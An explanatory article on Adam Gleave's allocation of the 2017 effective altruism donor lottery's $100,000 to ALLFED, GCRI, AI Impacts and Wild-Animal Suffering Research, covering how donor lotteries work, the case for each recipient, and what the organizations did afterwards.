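# Adam Gleave's report on allocating the 2017 donor lottery winnings

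## What a donor lottery is and how Gleave searched for recipients

In January 2018 Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student in artificial intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, won the right to direct $100,000 to charity through the effective altruism movement's 2017 donor lottery. Members of the movement use evidence and argument to work out how their money and time can do the most good. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all the money goes. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to how much they gave.

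Gleave split the money among four research organizations and explained the decision in *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018), posted on 12 November 2018 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Gleave wrote the report mainly for other donors, since several of the organizations still had "substantial funding gaps", meaning they could use more money well but did not expect to get it from anyone else. Gleave also hoped to reach people who were thinking of working for one of the organizations.

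### Where the idea came from

Evaluating a charity takes about as long for a donor with $1,000 as for one with $100,000. Foundations hire staff to do it. Most individual donors can't justify the time, and they also miss opportunities that require larger donations, such as providing seed money for a new organization.

EA Forum's *Donor lotteries* traces the idea to a 2014 blog post by Carl Shulman, a researcher who has consulted for the large funder Open Philanthropy. Shulman suggested that small donors make risky bets in Las Vegas or on Wall Street, which would turn a small donation into a small chance of a large one. Because casinos and brokers take a cut, he proposed in 2016 that donors bet with each other instead.

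*Donor lotteries* (Shulman, 2016) describes a small donor, Alice, and a much larger one, Bob, who share a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which donors recommend grants). Alice has a 1/100 chance of recommending where $100,000 from the fund should go. Otherwise, Bob allocates the money without her. Alice has to do research only if she wins, which cuts her expected research effort by 99%, and any research she does then informs a donation 100 times as large. If her best idea needs $1 million, she can repeat the process with a still larger donor, Carol.

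Shulman and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, ran the first real lottery in early 2017, with 18 participants and a pot of $45,650. Christiano (2017), in *Donor lottery details*, published a cryptographic hash of the terms before the draw. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and it changes if the text is altered, so nobody could change the terms without being detected once the random number was known.

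### The 2017 rules, step by step

For the second lottery, Shulman and Christiano asked the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, to take over running it. In *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery*, Deere (2017) set the pot at $100,000 and named Christiano as guarantor, the backer who ensures the pot reaches its promised size. Donors entered by giving money through CEA's website. The last day to enter was 10 January 2018, according to the EA Newsletter, and the draw took place on 31 January, according to Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery*.

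A donor's chance of winning is their donation divided by the size of the pot, so a $2,000 donation in a $100,000 pot gives a 2% chance. The winning number came from the public randomness beacon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes new random values on a fixed schedule. CEA had no control over the beacon, so no organizer could steer the prize. Every entrant could check the result.

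Giving What We Can, which runs the lotteries today, explains in the technical notes to its *Donor Lottery* how a beacon value picks a winner. The first ten hexadecimal digits of the value make a whole number between 0 and 1,099,511,627,775. Each entrant holds a "ticket", a stretch of that range proportional to their share of the pot. Say Alice gives $20,000, Bob $10,000 and Carol $30,000 towards a $100,000 pot. Alice's ticket is the first fifth of the range, from 0 to 219,902,325,554. Bob's covers the next tenth and Carol's the three tenths after that. The beacon value for midday on 1 December 2017 began 02FDF3FCCE, or 12,850,560,206 in decimal, which falls inside Alice's ticket.

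These three donors have put in only $60,000 between them, and the guarantor holds the unsold 40% of the range. According to a comment under *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery*, the guarantor adds the missing $40,000 if a donor wins, and decides where the donors' $60,000 goes if the number lands in the unsold part. The guarantor therefore has a 60% chance of paying $40,000 and a 40% chance of gaining control over $60,000. Both come to $24,000 in expectation, so backing the lottery costs the guarantor nothing on average.

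Donations beyond $100,000 open a second pot, or "block", of the same size. If a fourth donor, Dave, gives $50,000, he fills the last $40,000 of the first block and takes $10,000 of the second. The same winning number applies to both blocks. Dave's overall chance of winning is still 50%, he can win only one block, and the guarantor never has to cover more than one.

The purpose of these rules is to keep each entrant's odds and prize from depending on who else enters. In a comment on Deere's announcement, Shulman called worrying about fellow entrants with different priorities one of the most common mistakes. If a stranger who would choose bad charities buys 10% of the tickets, that 10% comes out of the guarantor's share or goes into a new block, and Alice still has her 20% chance at $100,000. In a lottery without a fixed pot, the stranger's entry would increase what Alice could win and reduce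 her chance of winning it. The one exception is when two entrants would fund the same organization and one gift would fill its funding gap, because each then has a reason to care whether the other wins.

Shulman considered a $100,000 pot large enough to pay for serious research, but small enough compared with total giving in most causes effective altruists support that the last dollar would still do nearly as much good as the first. A winner who wanted more could enter a bigger lottery afterwards, but could not reduce the size of a pot already won.

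The winner could only recommend where the money should go. CEA held the money and made the final decision, but it promised to follow the winner's recommendation unless it had a good reason not to, even if the recipient was outside the movement's usual causes. The lottery's organizers also wanted winners to publish their research. After one reader objected that feeling accountable would make the lottery less attractive to enter, the organizers decided to welcome write-ups but not require them.

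### Why research pays better for a winner

Someone who puts $1,000 into a $100,000 pot has a 1% chance of directing the full $100,000 and a 99% chance of directing nothing. The expected amount is 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000, the same as the donor would direct by giving the money away normally, so the lottery adds nothing on money alone.

The gain has to come from better decisions. Gleave spent about 45 hours on the process, according to *Should donor lottery winners write reports?*, a later EA Forum post, so he directed roughly $2,200 per hour. A donor who spent the same time on a $1,000 gift would direct $22 per hour. Suppose the research makes the donation 10% more valuable. For the small donor, this is worth $100, or a little over $2 an hour, and almost anyone would do better to work overtime and donate the pay. For the winner, it is worth $10,000, or $222 an hour. For an entrant with a 1%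 chance of winning, the expected workload is only 27 minutes.

*Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data*, posted by riceissa (2018), includes a table that lists $22,256.42 from Gleave to the donor lottery. If all of that went into the 2017 draw, Gleave had about a 22% chance of winning. Giving the same sum directly after 45 hours of research would have directed about $495 per hour, so winning multiplied the return on Gleave's time by about four and a half. The gain in the standard example is a hundredfold because that donor has only $1,000 to give. Someone with $22,000 already has a decent reason to research where to give it.

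The calculation also assumes that 45 hours of an amateur's work leads to a better decision than alternatives such as giving the money to a professional. In the discussion of *Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort*, a critical post on the EA Forum, a skeptic said it would be surprising if a random member of the movement could spend a dedicated week of perhaps 40 hours and outperform a manager at EA Funds, where selected grantmakers distribute other people's donations. Gleave spent only slightly longer than that. The skeptic thought a few months of work would make it more plausible.

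The objection is strong if the winner repeats a fund manager's work with less experience, but weaker if the winner knows something the manager doesn't or simply makes different mistakes. A winner who concludes after ten hours of research that the professionals know better can recommend that they get the money. The winner can choose whether to do research, and the main danger is overrating the results.

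### How Gleave looked for recipients

Gleave's report describes the philosophical background and search process so that readers can see the limits of the analysis. It also gives metrics for judging the grants later. The philosophy strongly affects a search like this, because research on charities cannot settle whether people who will live centuries from now count as much as people alive today, or how much a wild bird's suffering matters.

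On the final list, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), AI Impacts and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) study dangers or changes that could affect all of humanity, and Wild-Animal Suffering Research (WASR) studied the lives of animals in nature. The list includes no global health charity. Donors who share the values behind these choices can use a good deal of the reasoning, but it is much less useful to those who aren't concerned about wild animals or who think nobody can usefully influence the far future, however carefully each organization was evaluated.

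Narrowing the search early gives someone with 45 hours more time for each candidate. Ten candidates would get four and a half hours each, including time to read, talk to staff and write up the result, while fifty would get less than an hour each. But a mistake at this first stage is hard to catch later, because even the best organization in a discarded field never gets a close look.

A donor in Gleave's position also has to consider funding gaps, especially when judging large, well-funded organizations. If a big foundation would have covered an organization's budget anyway, a gift of $100,000 mostly saves the foundation $100,000. The same gift may let a small organization with no other likely funder hire someone it otherwise couldn't. This favors small recipients, and Gleave's remark that substantial funding gaps remained suggests they could have used more than $100,000.

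But a funding gap may mean either that large funders never looked at a project, perhaps because the grant was too small to be worth their staff's time, or that they looked and decided against it. A donor who skips well-funded organizations avoids paying for work that would have happened anyway, but also funds more projects that better-informed people turned down.

Shulman's *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* argues that small donors can do at least as well as "giga-donors" such as Open Philanthropy by "letting themselves be funged". When a small donor pays for something a large funder would have supported, the large funder moves its money to its next-best option, so the small donor's gift is worth about as much as the large funder's marginal grant. Shulman wanted lottery winners to use research and the option of a larger lottery to find something better. To meet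 that standard, a neglected organization must not only have room for more money but also do more good with it than the last grant a professional funder would make.

In the discussion of *Should donor lottery winners write reports?*, one commenter argued that writing reports like Gleave's pushes winners toward grants they can defend in public, and away from projects that are new, small or risky, or whose merits depend on private knowledge. Institutional funders already favor safe, established projects. The commenter guessed that winners could have two to ten times as much impact by funding projects that institutions would not.

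Another participant doubted that the typical entrant has any such private knowledge. They argued that donors must hear about a promising unknown before they can fund it, and most entrants lack the contacts. They added that requiring winners to explain their decisions would weed out grants with no good justification, public or private. The first commenter answered that the issue was trust more than secrecy, since everyone knows some people whose judgment or ability they can vouch for but strangers cannot. The commenter could list perhaps a dozen such opportunities and supposed that a typical winner would have at least one or two.

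Both views could be right about different winners. Gleave's four recipients were all named organizations with research that other donors could read and assess, and he gave no money to an unknown individual on the strength of personal acquaintance. This is what one would expect if publicity narrowed his choice, but also if he wanted other donors to be able to follow and had little use for a grant that only one person could judge.

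## Where the $100,000 went and why

Gleave gave most of the money to one organization.

| Recipient | What it studied | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ALLFED | How to feed people after a global catastrophe | $70,000 |
| GCRI | Nuclear war, AI and other global dangers | Part of the remaining $30,000; exact amount not found |
| AI Impacts | When advanced AI might arrive and what would follow | Part of the remaining $30,000; exact amount not found |
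| WASR | The lives of wild animals | Part of the remaining $30,000; exact amount not found |

ALLFED (2018) announced its $70,000 award in a progress report on the EA Forum. Less than 30% of the $100,000 went to work on AI, although that was Gleave's own field, because the other $30,000 also funded WASR, and GCRI studied other subjects besides AI.

The arguments below for each recipient come from the organizations themselves and other reviewers, and may not reflect Gleave's own reasoning.

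A donor who wants only to do the most good should give to the best option until another dollar would do more good at the second-best. In the post that announced the award, ALLFED wrote that "considerable room exists for more funding", so it could have used more than the $70,000 Gleave gave it. Perhaps Gleave expected the next $30,000 to do noticeably less good there than the first $70,000. He may also have wanted to spread the money in case he was wrong about ALLFED, or to publicly endorse the other three recipients.

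NunoSempere (2021), in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, assumed that relatively young organizations like these four paid a new researcher $20,000 to $40,000 a year. At those salaries, $70,000 would pay one person for 21 to 42 months.

### ALLFED and food without sunlight

A large nuclear war could set cities on fire. If the fires merged into firestorms, their heat could carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would then dim the sun for years, and harvests would fail across much of the world. This is known as nuclear winter. Food stocks would last months, and most of the deaths would be from hunger in countries that weren't bombed. A very large volcanic eruption could also dim the sun and cause harvests to fail.

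ALLFED studied "alternate foods" that people could eat in the meantime. These foods draw on biomass or fossil fuels and don't depend on current sunlight. Mushrooms can grow on dead trees, for example, and some bacteria that live on natural gas are edible. David Denkenberger, the engineer who led ALLFED, had already written a book on the subject, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*. ALLFED presented itself as potentially very cost-effective for donors who care about poor people alive today and for those who want to prevent human extinction or collapse.

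That claim depends on how likely a nuclear war is. Denkenberger's model used a range from earlier work by Tony Barrett of GCRI, which went as high as 7% a year. When a forum reader questioned this, Denkenberger agreed that 72 years without a nuclear war should cut off the top of the range. He also gave a simpler estimate of 1/(72 + 2), or about 1.4% a year, which comes from treating every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start and then updating on those 72 years. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 20 years is 20/93, a little over one in five.

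The estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption because there is so little data. Another standard starting assumption, which puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and near 100%, gives 0.5/73, or about 0.7% a year. Neither method uses anything we know about arsenals, alliances or near misses. ALLFED later lowered the probability of nuclear war in its models.

The war would also have to darken the sky, and climate scientists disagree sharply about whether it would. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory concluded in 2018 that a limited nuclear exchange was highly unlikely to cool the planet much. In 2022 a group linked to Rutgers University estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion.

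*A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the EA Forum, attributes most of the gap to disagreement over whether firestorms form at all. The Los Alamos team found them very unlikely even with plenty of fuel, so almost no soot reached the stratosphere in its simulations. A team at Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, did not estimate how often firestorms would form, but found a significant probability that soot would rise high if they did. Based on the literature, the post argues that a firestorm would probably send up significant amounts of soot, and that this view is not limited to the Rutgers group.

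The Hiroshima bomb caused a firestorm whose plume reached the stratosphere. The Los Alamos model could not reproduce it, which casts some doubt on the laboratory's result. The two laboratories also modeled only fission weapons, which are much smaller than most of the warheads the United States and Russia have aimed at each other. Even if Los Alamos is right about a regional war, a donor can't infer much about a full-scale one.

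Denkenberger thought a nuclear war was fairly unlikely to cause a nuclear winter, since the attackers might target factories or each other's missiles instead of cities. If they aimed to kill as many people as possible, he put the chance at around half. A donor who rejected nuclear winter entirely would still have had some reason, though a weaker one, to prepare for a loss of sunlight, because large volcanic eruptions could also cause one. ALLFED later estimated that eruptions of the largest class would kill about as many people in expectation as those one class below, which are smaller but more frequent.

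ALLFED argued that a small research group could make a difference in advance because research costs little and hardly anyone had done it. By its account, there were no basic studies of how food production, consumption and trade would respond to a loss of sunlight before organizations like it began work. One objection is that governments facing famine would do this research themselves, very fast and with far more money. In that case, the grant would give them a head start of some months, which could matter a great deal when food stocks also last months. But officials would have to know about the plans and trust them, and countries would have to keep trading with each other despite strong motives to hoard.

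A rough estimate of the cost per life saved starts with the 1.4% annual chance of war, a 50% chance that war brings nuclear winter, and five billion deaths if it does. If $70,000 of research would reduce the death toll by one part in a million, or 5,000 people, it would save an expected 5,000 × 0.014 × 0.5 = 35 lives for every year the research stays useful. If it is useful for only one year, the cost is $2,000 per life, which would compete with the best global health charities. With a 0.7% annual chance of war and a 10% chance of nuclear winter, the cost rises to $20,000 per life.

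Those adjustments change the answer by a factor of ten. The one-in-a-million figure matters far more, and I know of no way to measure it.

 At one part in a billion, the first calculation gives $2 million per life.

Denkenberger argued that alternate foods probably save the lives of people alive today more cheaply than the top charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. MichaelA, a commenter on NunoSempere's post who had donated to ALLFED, thought that its models had noticeable problems and that many people would find claims like this one unlikely. He still broadly agreed with the conclusions, and said that explicit models at least make errors easier to find. ALLFED later defended one of its cost-effectiveness papers by saying that the result would reverse only if three to five of the most important inputs took pessimistic values at once. That is reassuring if errors in the inputs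 are independent, but less so if the same people chose all the ranges and were consistently optimistic.

For a donor concerned with the long-term future, the deaths are only part of the loss. Mass starvation could bring down governments and perhaps civilization, and no one knows how well the survivors would rebuild. Denkenberger pointed out that a nuclear war could damage the far future even without a nuclear winter, for instance by leaving people with worse values in charge when advanced AI arrives. This is a good reason to prevent nuclear war, but it adds little to the case for ALLFED, because alternate foods help most when harvests fail.

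### GCRI and AI Impacts

Both organizations tried to help other people make better decisions about AI, rather than building AI systems or designing safety techniques themselves, so their effect on risk is indirect and hard to trace.

AI Impacts was a small group that worked mostly on forecasting. Its main achievement in 2017 was a survey asking hundreds of AI researchers when machines would outperform people at various tasks. Such forecasts affect what safety researchers should do now. Studying current methods and spending money quickly makes sense if very capable AI is ten years away, but training students and building institutions looks better if it is 60 years away. Most respondents also found the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe at least somewhat plausible, which made it harder to dismiss the worry as one that only outsiders held.

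The survey's weakness is that experts' forecasts may be poor, and asking more experts wouldn't fix that. If they are poor, the survey is mainly useful for showing what the field believes.

GCRI, run by Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, covered a wider range of dangers. Baum had surveyed every project he could find that was trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of what people can do, and recorded how much each engaged with safety. Anyone who wants to regulate these projects, or persuade the people running them to be careful, first needs to know which ones exist. GCRI had also criticized talk of an AI "arms race". Baum had proposed that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers stop arguing and unite against those who weren't worried at all.

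Larks, a pseudonymous author who reviews AI safety charities every year, reviewed this work in 2017. Larks admired Baum's survey but wanted it to separate serious contenders from minor ones, since DeepMind was far more capable than many of the other groups listed. Larks found the criticism of arms-race language insightful and practical, but not the proposed alliance. People worried about the long term rarely attacked the other side anyway, and persuading the other side to stop attacking them seemed about as hard as converting it.

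Larks also objected to Baum's argument about teaching AI systems human values. Baum held that programmers would still have to choose whose values to count, how to measure them and how to combine them, so they might as well choose the ethics directly. Larks replied that averaging many people's views might bring the result closer to the right answer even if nobody could check it independently.

GCRI's low cost stood out most. It spent about $117,000 in 2017, less than the year before, because its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security had ended. Larks called this "shockingly low considering their productivity". At that rate, $10,000 would have kept the institute running for about a month. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a larger group that works on the mathematics of safe AI, spent roughly $1.9 million that year and would have spent that $10,000 in two days.

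Larks's 2018 review allows a rough comparison of costs per paper. According to NunoSempere, the AI safety organization that Larks preferred that year had turned about $3 million into 12 papers or projects, counting coauthored ones as half, or $250,000 each. Larks's 2017 review discussed six GCRI publications from that year, which works out at under $20,000 each. The gap overstates GCRI's advantage, since two of the six were general introductions to catastrophic risk, and original technical results differ in kind from policy papers. But GCRI would still look cheaper per paper after a large discount for quality.

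Gleave gave nothing to MIRI or the other large groups in the field, and their finances suggest why a donor with $100,000 might give elsewhere. Open Philanthropy had recently granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had an annual budget of about £750,000, and Larks guessed that a little under half of it went to AI. Larks had endorsed MIRI in 2016 but neither donated to it nor recommended it in 2018.

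Larks also wanted independent donors so that the health of the AI safety field would not depend on one person. In 2017 Nick Beckstead managed the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, and worked on grants at Open Philanthropy, which probably made him the field's most important funder. Larks held this view despite thinking Beckstead was better informed than most people, Larks included. A lottery winner who backs a small institute provides a second opinion on what to fund.

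Larks's principles fit Gleave's choices less well when it came to young organizations. Larks compared each group's published work with its budget, and accepted that this favored established groups. Larks argued that the newer an organization is, the more of its money should come from people who know it closely, much as startups raise money from specialists before they sell shares to the public. ALLFED had introduced itself to the EA Forum only in 2017, and Gleave gave it 70% of the pot after about 45 hours of work on all the candidates combined. But ALLFED's founder, Denkenberger, had a longer record than ALLFED did. Larks had singled out his book as especially valuable in the GCRI section of the 2017 review, and had set it aside only because it wasn't about AI.

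### WASR and the long-term future

Wild animals vastly outnumber people and farm animals, and many species produce hundreds or thousands of young, most of which die soon after birth. WASR studied what these animals' lives are like and whether people could ever improve them. In 2018 almost nobody treated these as scientific questions.

A donor focused on the far future might fund WASR's work even without expecting it to help any animal soon. Unlike ALLFED's work, which bears on whether civilization survives, WASR's could affect how a surviving civilization treats animals. People may one day have much more power over nature than they do now, and might carry ecosystems to other planets. How they use that power will depend partly on whether they think wild animals' suffering matters and whether they know anything about it. A field of research takes decades to establish, and the first few grants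 may shape what it becomes.

The argument holds only if early research grows into a lasting field, the field changes attitudes, and the new attitudes survive for centuries. Future people might also come to care about wild animals without WASR's help, or they might intervene in ecosystems they don't understand and make things worse.

A more immediate doubt is whether Gleave's contribution increased WASR's funding. The EA Animal Welfare Fund gave the Effective Altruism Foundation $30,000 in April 2017 and $50,000 in November 2017 for research on wild-animal suffering, then gave WASR $100,000 in March 2018. Lewis Bollard made all three grants, which total $180,000 in under a year. The last was more than three times what Gleave had left for three organizations. If Bollard would have covered whatever WASR still needed, Gleave's contribution mostly freed money for the fund's next-best animal charity.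 That would have been worth less to a donor who cared about WASR because of the far future than to one who cared about animals in general.

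## What the four recipients did afterwards

Gleave published metrics for judging the grants later, but he doesn't seem to have written a second report on how they turned out. The EA Forum's *Donor lotteries* lists one report by him, from 2018, and three from 2020 by two later winners. Donors who want to know the results have to look at what each organization published, who funded it next and whether it is still operating.

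### How large the grants were for the recipients

A grant may decide whether an organization survives if it covers most of the annual budget, but usually won't if it covers only a tenth. Gleave divided $30,000 among GCRI, AI Impacts and WASR, so an equal split would have given each of them $10,000.

| Recipient | Other money around 2018 | $10,000 as a share of it | $30,000 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
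| GCRI | Spent $117,000 in 2017 | 9% | 26% |
| AI Impacts | $50,000 a year from Open Philanthropy | 20% | 60% |
| WASR | $100,000 from the EA Animal Welfare Fund | 10% | 30% |

The figure for GCRI is its total spending, but the figures for AI Impacts and WASR are each a single funder's grant, so Gleave's donations probably made up a smaller share of those two budgets than the table suggests. The AI Impacts figure comes from Longterm Wiki, an online database of grants, which lists $100,000 over two years to renew support that began in December 2016.

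ALLFED, which had existed only since 2017, got much more. Its $70,000 was 60% of what GCRI, an older institute, had spent in a year. The grant was probably a large share of ALLFED's total for 2018, though the exact share can't be calculated without that figure.

### ALLFED

After the grant, ALLFED's researchers studied whether people could produce the proposed foods quickly and cheaply enough to matter. In 2020 they modeled how fast farmers in the tropics could build simple greenhouses to grow ordinary crops under a dimmed sun. Later papers covered protein from bacteria that live on hydrogen or natural gas.

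By the mid-2020s ALLFED was publishing far more. Denkenberger (2025), in *ALLFED emergency appeal*, counted 16 academic papers submitted in 2024. JuanGarcia (2025), in *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience*, counted 16 released in 2025. The 2025 figure is weak evidence of how ALLFED coped with the cuts it made that year, because papers usually come out months or years after the work behind them.

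ALLFED has also widened its research since 2018, when the main worry was soot filling the sky. It now studies what would happen if a pandemic, a cyberattack or the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion shut down electricity and industry. In its middle estimate for a full-scale war between NATO and Russia, about 30 million tonnes of soot would cut crop yields by roughly 35%, and the loss of fertilizer, fuel and other farm inputs would cut them by about 20%. If the second cut applies to what is left after the first, yields fall to 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% of normal, before counting the breakdown of trade.

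According to JuanGarcia, ALLFED had identified technology that could feed everyone on Earth, even after some of the worst disasters imaginable. Much of the support for this big claim is still theoretical. ALLFED was looking for $100,000 to grow crops in a chamber that imitates nuclear winter, and $200,000 to $600,000 for a larger crop pilot that would also test how far farmers could expand cropland. Both would be natural early checks on the models, but eight years after its founding ALLFED still hadn't found the money for them.

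ALLFED's plans are of little use unless governments take them up. According to Denkenberger, ALLFED helped the governments of the United Kingdom and Argentina, and Sweden's presidency of the Nordic Council, prepare for sudden food shocks. In 2025 it added federal collaborations in Australia, a policy circular on regional cooperation with Southeast Asia and some work in Brazil. All of this work is advisory, and neither appeal mentions a law, a stockpile or a funded national program that came out of it. JuanGarcia conceded that the policy and economic side still had to be developed. Still, having several governments take its advice is real progress for an organization that was introducing itself on an internet forum in 2017.

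The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes donations from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, provided most of ALLFED's funding for years. At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that it would get far less from the fund than it expected, because the fund was moving towards AI safety. Denkenberger appealed for $800,000 during 2025 and warned that without it ALLFED would have to halve its budget and make large staff cuts in June.

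The appeal fell short, and by November ALLFED had halved its programs and its team and put several projects on hold. It then needed about $400,000 on top of what it expected from major funders to keep the core team and the most important projects going for another year. A group of donors offered to match up to $20,000 in gifts.

ALLFED had also asked for more money before the crisis. *2023 ALLFED marginal funding appeal* (2023) lists needs totalling between $470,000 and $850,000 for research, policy and technology pilots. That money was for expansion, but much of what ALLFED asked for two years later was to keep people employed.

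Denkenberger told donors that AI also makes other disasters more likely. It could raise tensions between nuclear powers, help someone engineer a pandemic or make attacks on power grids easier. He agreed that AI safety should get more money in total than food resilience, and argued only that the next dollar would do about as much good at ALLFED as it would in AI safety. He wrote that ALLFED's annual needs were less than 1% of what the effective altruism community spent on AI safety. This is a reasonable argument about how to divide a budget, but it depends on ALLFED's work reducing deaths by enough, which the war in Ukraine, new AI models and shifting budgets don't help anyone measure.

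Outside estimates of the value of this kind of work vary widely. CEARCH, a research group that looks for promising causes, put policy advocacy for surviving a nuclear or volcanic winter at around 30 times the cost-effectiveness of a typical charity recommended by GiveWell. A commenter on the emergency appeal put similar advocacy at 4.08 times, and thought that donations to ALLFED itself saved lives about as cheaply as GiveWell's top charities. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities, another research group, estimated that a project to demonstrate rapid food production would cost $260 million for each 0.01 percentage points it took off the risk of an existential catastrophe. That was within her $500 million limit for a good project, but her 70% confidence interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion.

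Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, was never convinced to fund ALLFED. One reader of ALLFED's appeal gave about $6,000 and was considering giving more, but first wanted to know why Open Philanthropy wasn't funding it. ALLFED replied that it had never received a grant from Open Philanthropy, and that several teams there had discussed its request and found no fit but had given no direct reason. By then ALLFED's funding gap was not an oversight, because people with far more time than Gleave had considered the request and declined it. They may have judged the work too weak, or it may have fit none of their programs. JuanGarcia favored the second explanation, pointing out that Open Philanthropy listed no priorities in nuclear, climate or general resilience work outside AI and biological risks.

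### AI Impacts

In 2020 AI Impacts published the results of a long search for technologies that had improved in sudden jumps. It found at least ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons, for example, abruptly multiplied the energy in a kilogram of explosive. A sudden jump in AI would leave much less time to prepare than steady progress would. The small number of jumps found in such a long search also shows that they are uncommon.

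The group is still best known for its surveys. For each one, it asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when "unaided machines" could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption. It then combined the answers into one forecast.

| Survey | Researchers who answered | Year by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance |
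|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The forecast barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys.

AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines could do any job, rather than any task, better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 answer for tasks, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The change in wording moved the forecast about five times as far as everything that happened between the surveys, including the release of ChatGPT. This matters to anyone using the 2047 date to plan a research career.

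The answers about danger were more stable and probably had more influence. In 2022, 48% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on how AI Impacts asked the question. Journalists and campaigners have often quoted these figures. In each of these years, about one in six of the researchers contacted replied. Those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, although the invitations didn't mention extinction.

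Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, paid for much of this. Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists a $345,000 grant for a survey, following other support in June 2022. If Gleave gave AI Impacts $10,000, the survey grant alone was more than 34 times as large. The first survey was finished before Gleave won the lottery, and the later ones had a rich funder that had supported AI Impacts since 2016. His money may have helped the search for sudden jumps, which took place in the years right after his grant, but the surveys are unlikely to have depended on it. It is less clear how AI Impacts has funded itself since the 2023 survey.

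### GCRI

GCRI remained small and productive. In 2018 Baum, Barrett and their colleague Robert de Neufville published a model of the ways a nuclear war might start and a list of 60 past incidents that might have led to one. ALLFED's estimates depend on this kind of work. Baum also wrote two papers that year on false claims about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and how to correct them.

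At the end of 2020 the institute repeated its survey of projects trying to build artificial general intelligence. It counted 72 active projects in 37 countries, compared with 45 in 30 countries in 2017. Some of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

In December 2018, a month after Gleave's report appeared, GCRI announced a $250,000 donation from the philanthropist Gordon Irlam for its work on AI. That was more than twice what the institute had spent in all of 2017 and at least eight times Gleave's grant. The timing gives no reason to think the report influenced the gift, since gifts of that size usually take longer than a month to arrange. If the report did help persuade Irlam, it did far more for GCRI than the grant did.

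Barrett later went on to write risk-management standards for AI at Berkeley, while Baum stayed as director of GCRI. In 2024 Baum published an assessment of whether large language models could take over the world, and concluded that the models of the time fell well short of that ability. GCRI never grew as ALLFED did, and its current budget and staff are hard to establish, but it kept some loyal individual donors. In a 2021 comment on NunoSempere's post, MichaelA named it as one of the three places he had given the most to, along with ALLFED and the Long-Term Future Fund.

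### WASR and Wild Animal Initiative

A few months after the report, in 2019, WASR merged with Utility Farm, a group Abraham Rowe had founded in 2016, to form Wild Animal Initiative. Utility Farm was the surviving legal entity, so it took over WASR's funds and changed its own name. Any of Gleave's money that WASR hadn't spent by then therefore went to an organization he hadn't chosen, though its purpose was nearly the same.

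The merged group, Wild Animal Initiative, did well. Animal Charity Evaluators has recommended it to donors since 2020. The EA Animal Welfare Fund, which had been WASR's main known supporter, gave it $360,000 to cover 2021, and EA Funds' *March - April 2022* lists another $400,000 for general operating expenses. Its revenue in 2024 was $2,487,849, about 25 times the fund's last grant to WASR. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* (2026) reports that the whole Animal Welfare Fund approved a similar amount, $2,482,552, for 21 grantees in that half-year.

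Much of that money goes towards building an academic field. Wild Animal Initiative funds university research, does its own, and works on methods for measuring the welfare of wild animals. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Wild Animal Initiative* describes plans to bring in more scientists, present findings at leading conferences, publish more papers and form partnerships with research institutions. The far-future case for funding WASR depended on early research growing into a lasting field, which now looks considerably more likely than it did in 2018. It will take much longer to find out whether the field will change attitudes permanently.

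WASR's contribution is hard to isolate. Utility Farm already existed and was interested in the same animals, so something like Wild Animal Initiative might have appeared even if WASR had closed in 2018. WASR was also unlikely to close for lack of $10,000, because the Animal Welfare Fund was already supporting it and went on to fund its successor for years.

### Whether the grants made the difference

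ALLFED is the only recipient whose course Gleave's money could plausibly have changed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later provided most of ALLFED's income, but it made its first grants in 2019 and didn't yet exist when Gleave chose ALLFED. A young group is easier to fund once it can show a year of papers and a few employees.

But Denkenberger had a university job and had been publishing on the subject for years before he founded ALLFED, so some of the research would have gone on without any grant. Suppose there was a one in ten chance that ALLFED would have collapsed without the $70,000, and that the money otherwise made no lasting difference. ALLFED has since done seven years of work, and a tenth of that, or about eight months, would be due to the grant. Whatever the money bought directly is additional. In 2025 ALLFED put the cost of one researcher with support at $80,000 a year, and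 at that rate $70,000 would pay for ten and a half months of a researcher's time. It would have paid for more in 2018, when salaries were lower.

I think the chance of collapse is one in ten or lower, mostly because of the university job, but nobody outside ALLFED is in a good position to judge.

The grant may also have helped ALLFED's reputation. In 2021, NunoSempere thought it had substantially boosted ALLFED's money and status, and took the fact that ALLFED was doing well as a sign that the report was having an effect. By the same reasoning, the 2025 cuts would suggest that the report had failed. Both inferences are weak. ALLFED grew largely because its main funder liked it, and shrank because that funder changed priorities six years after Gleave's decision.

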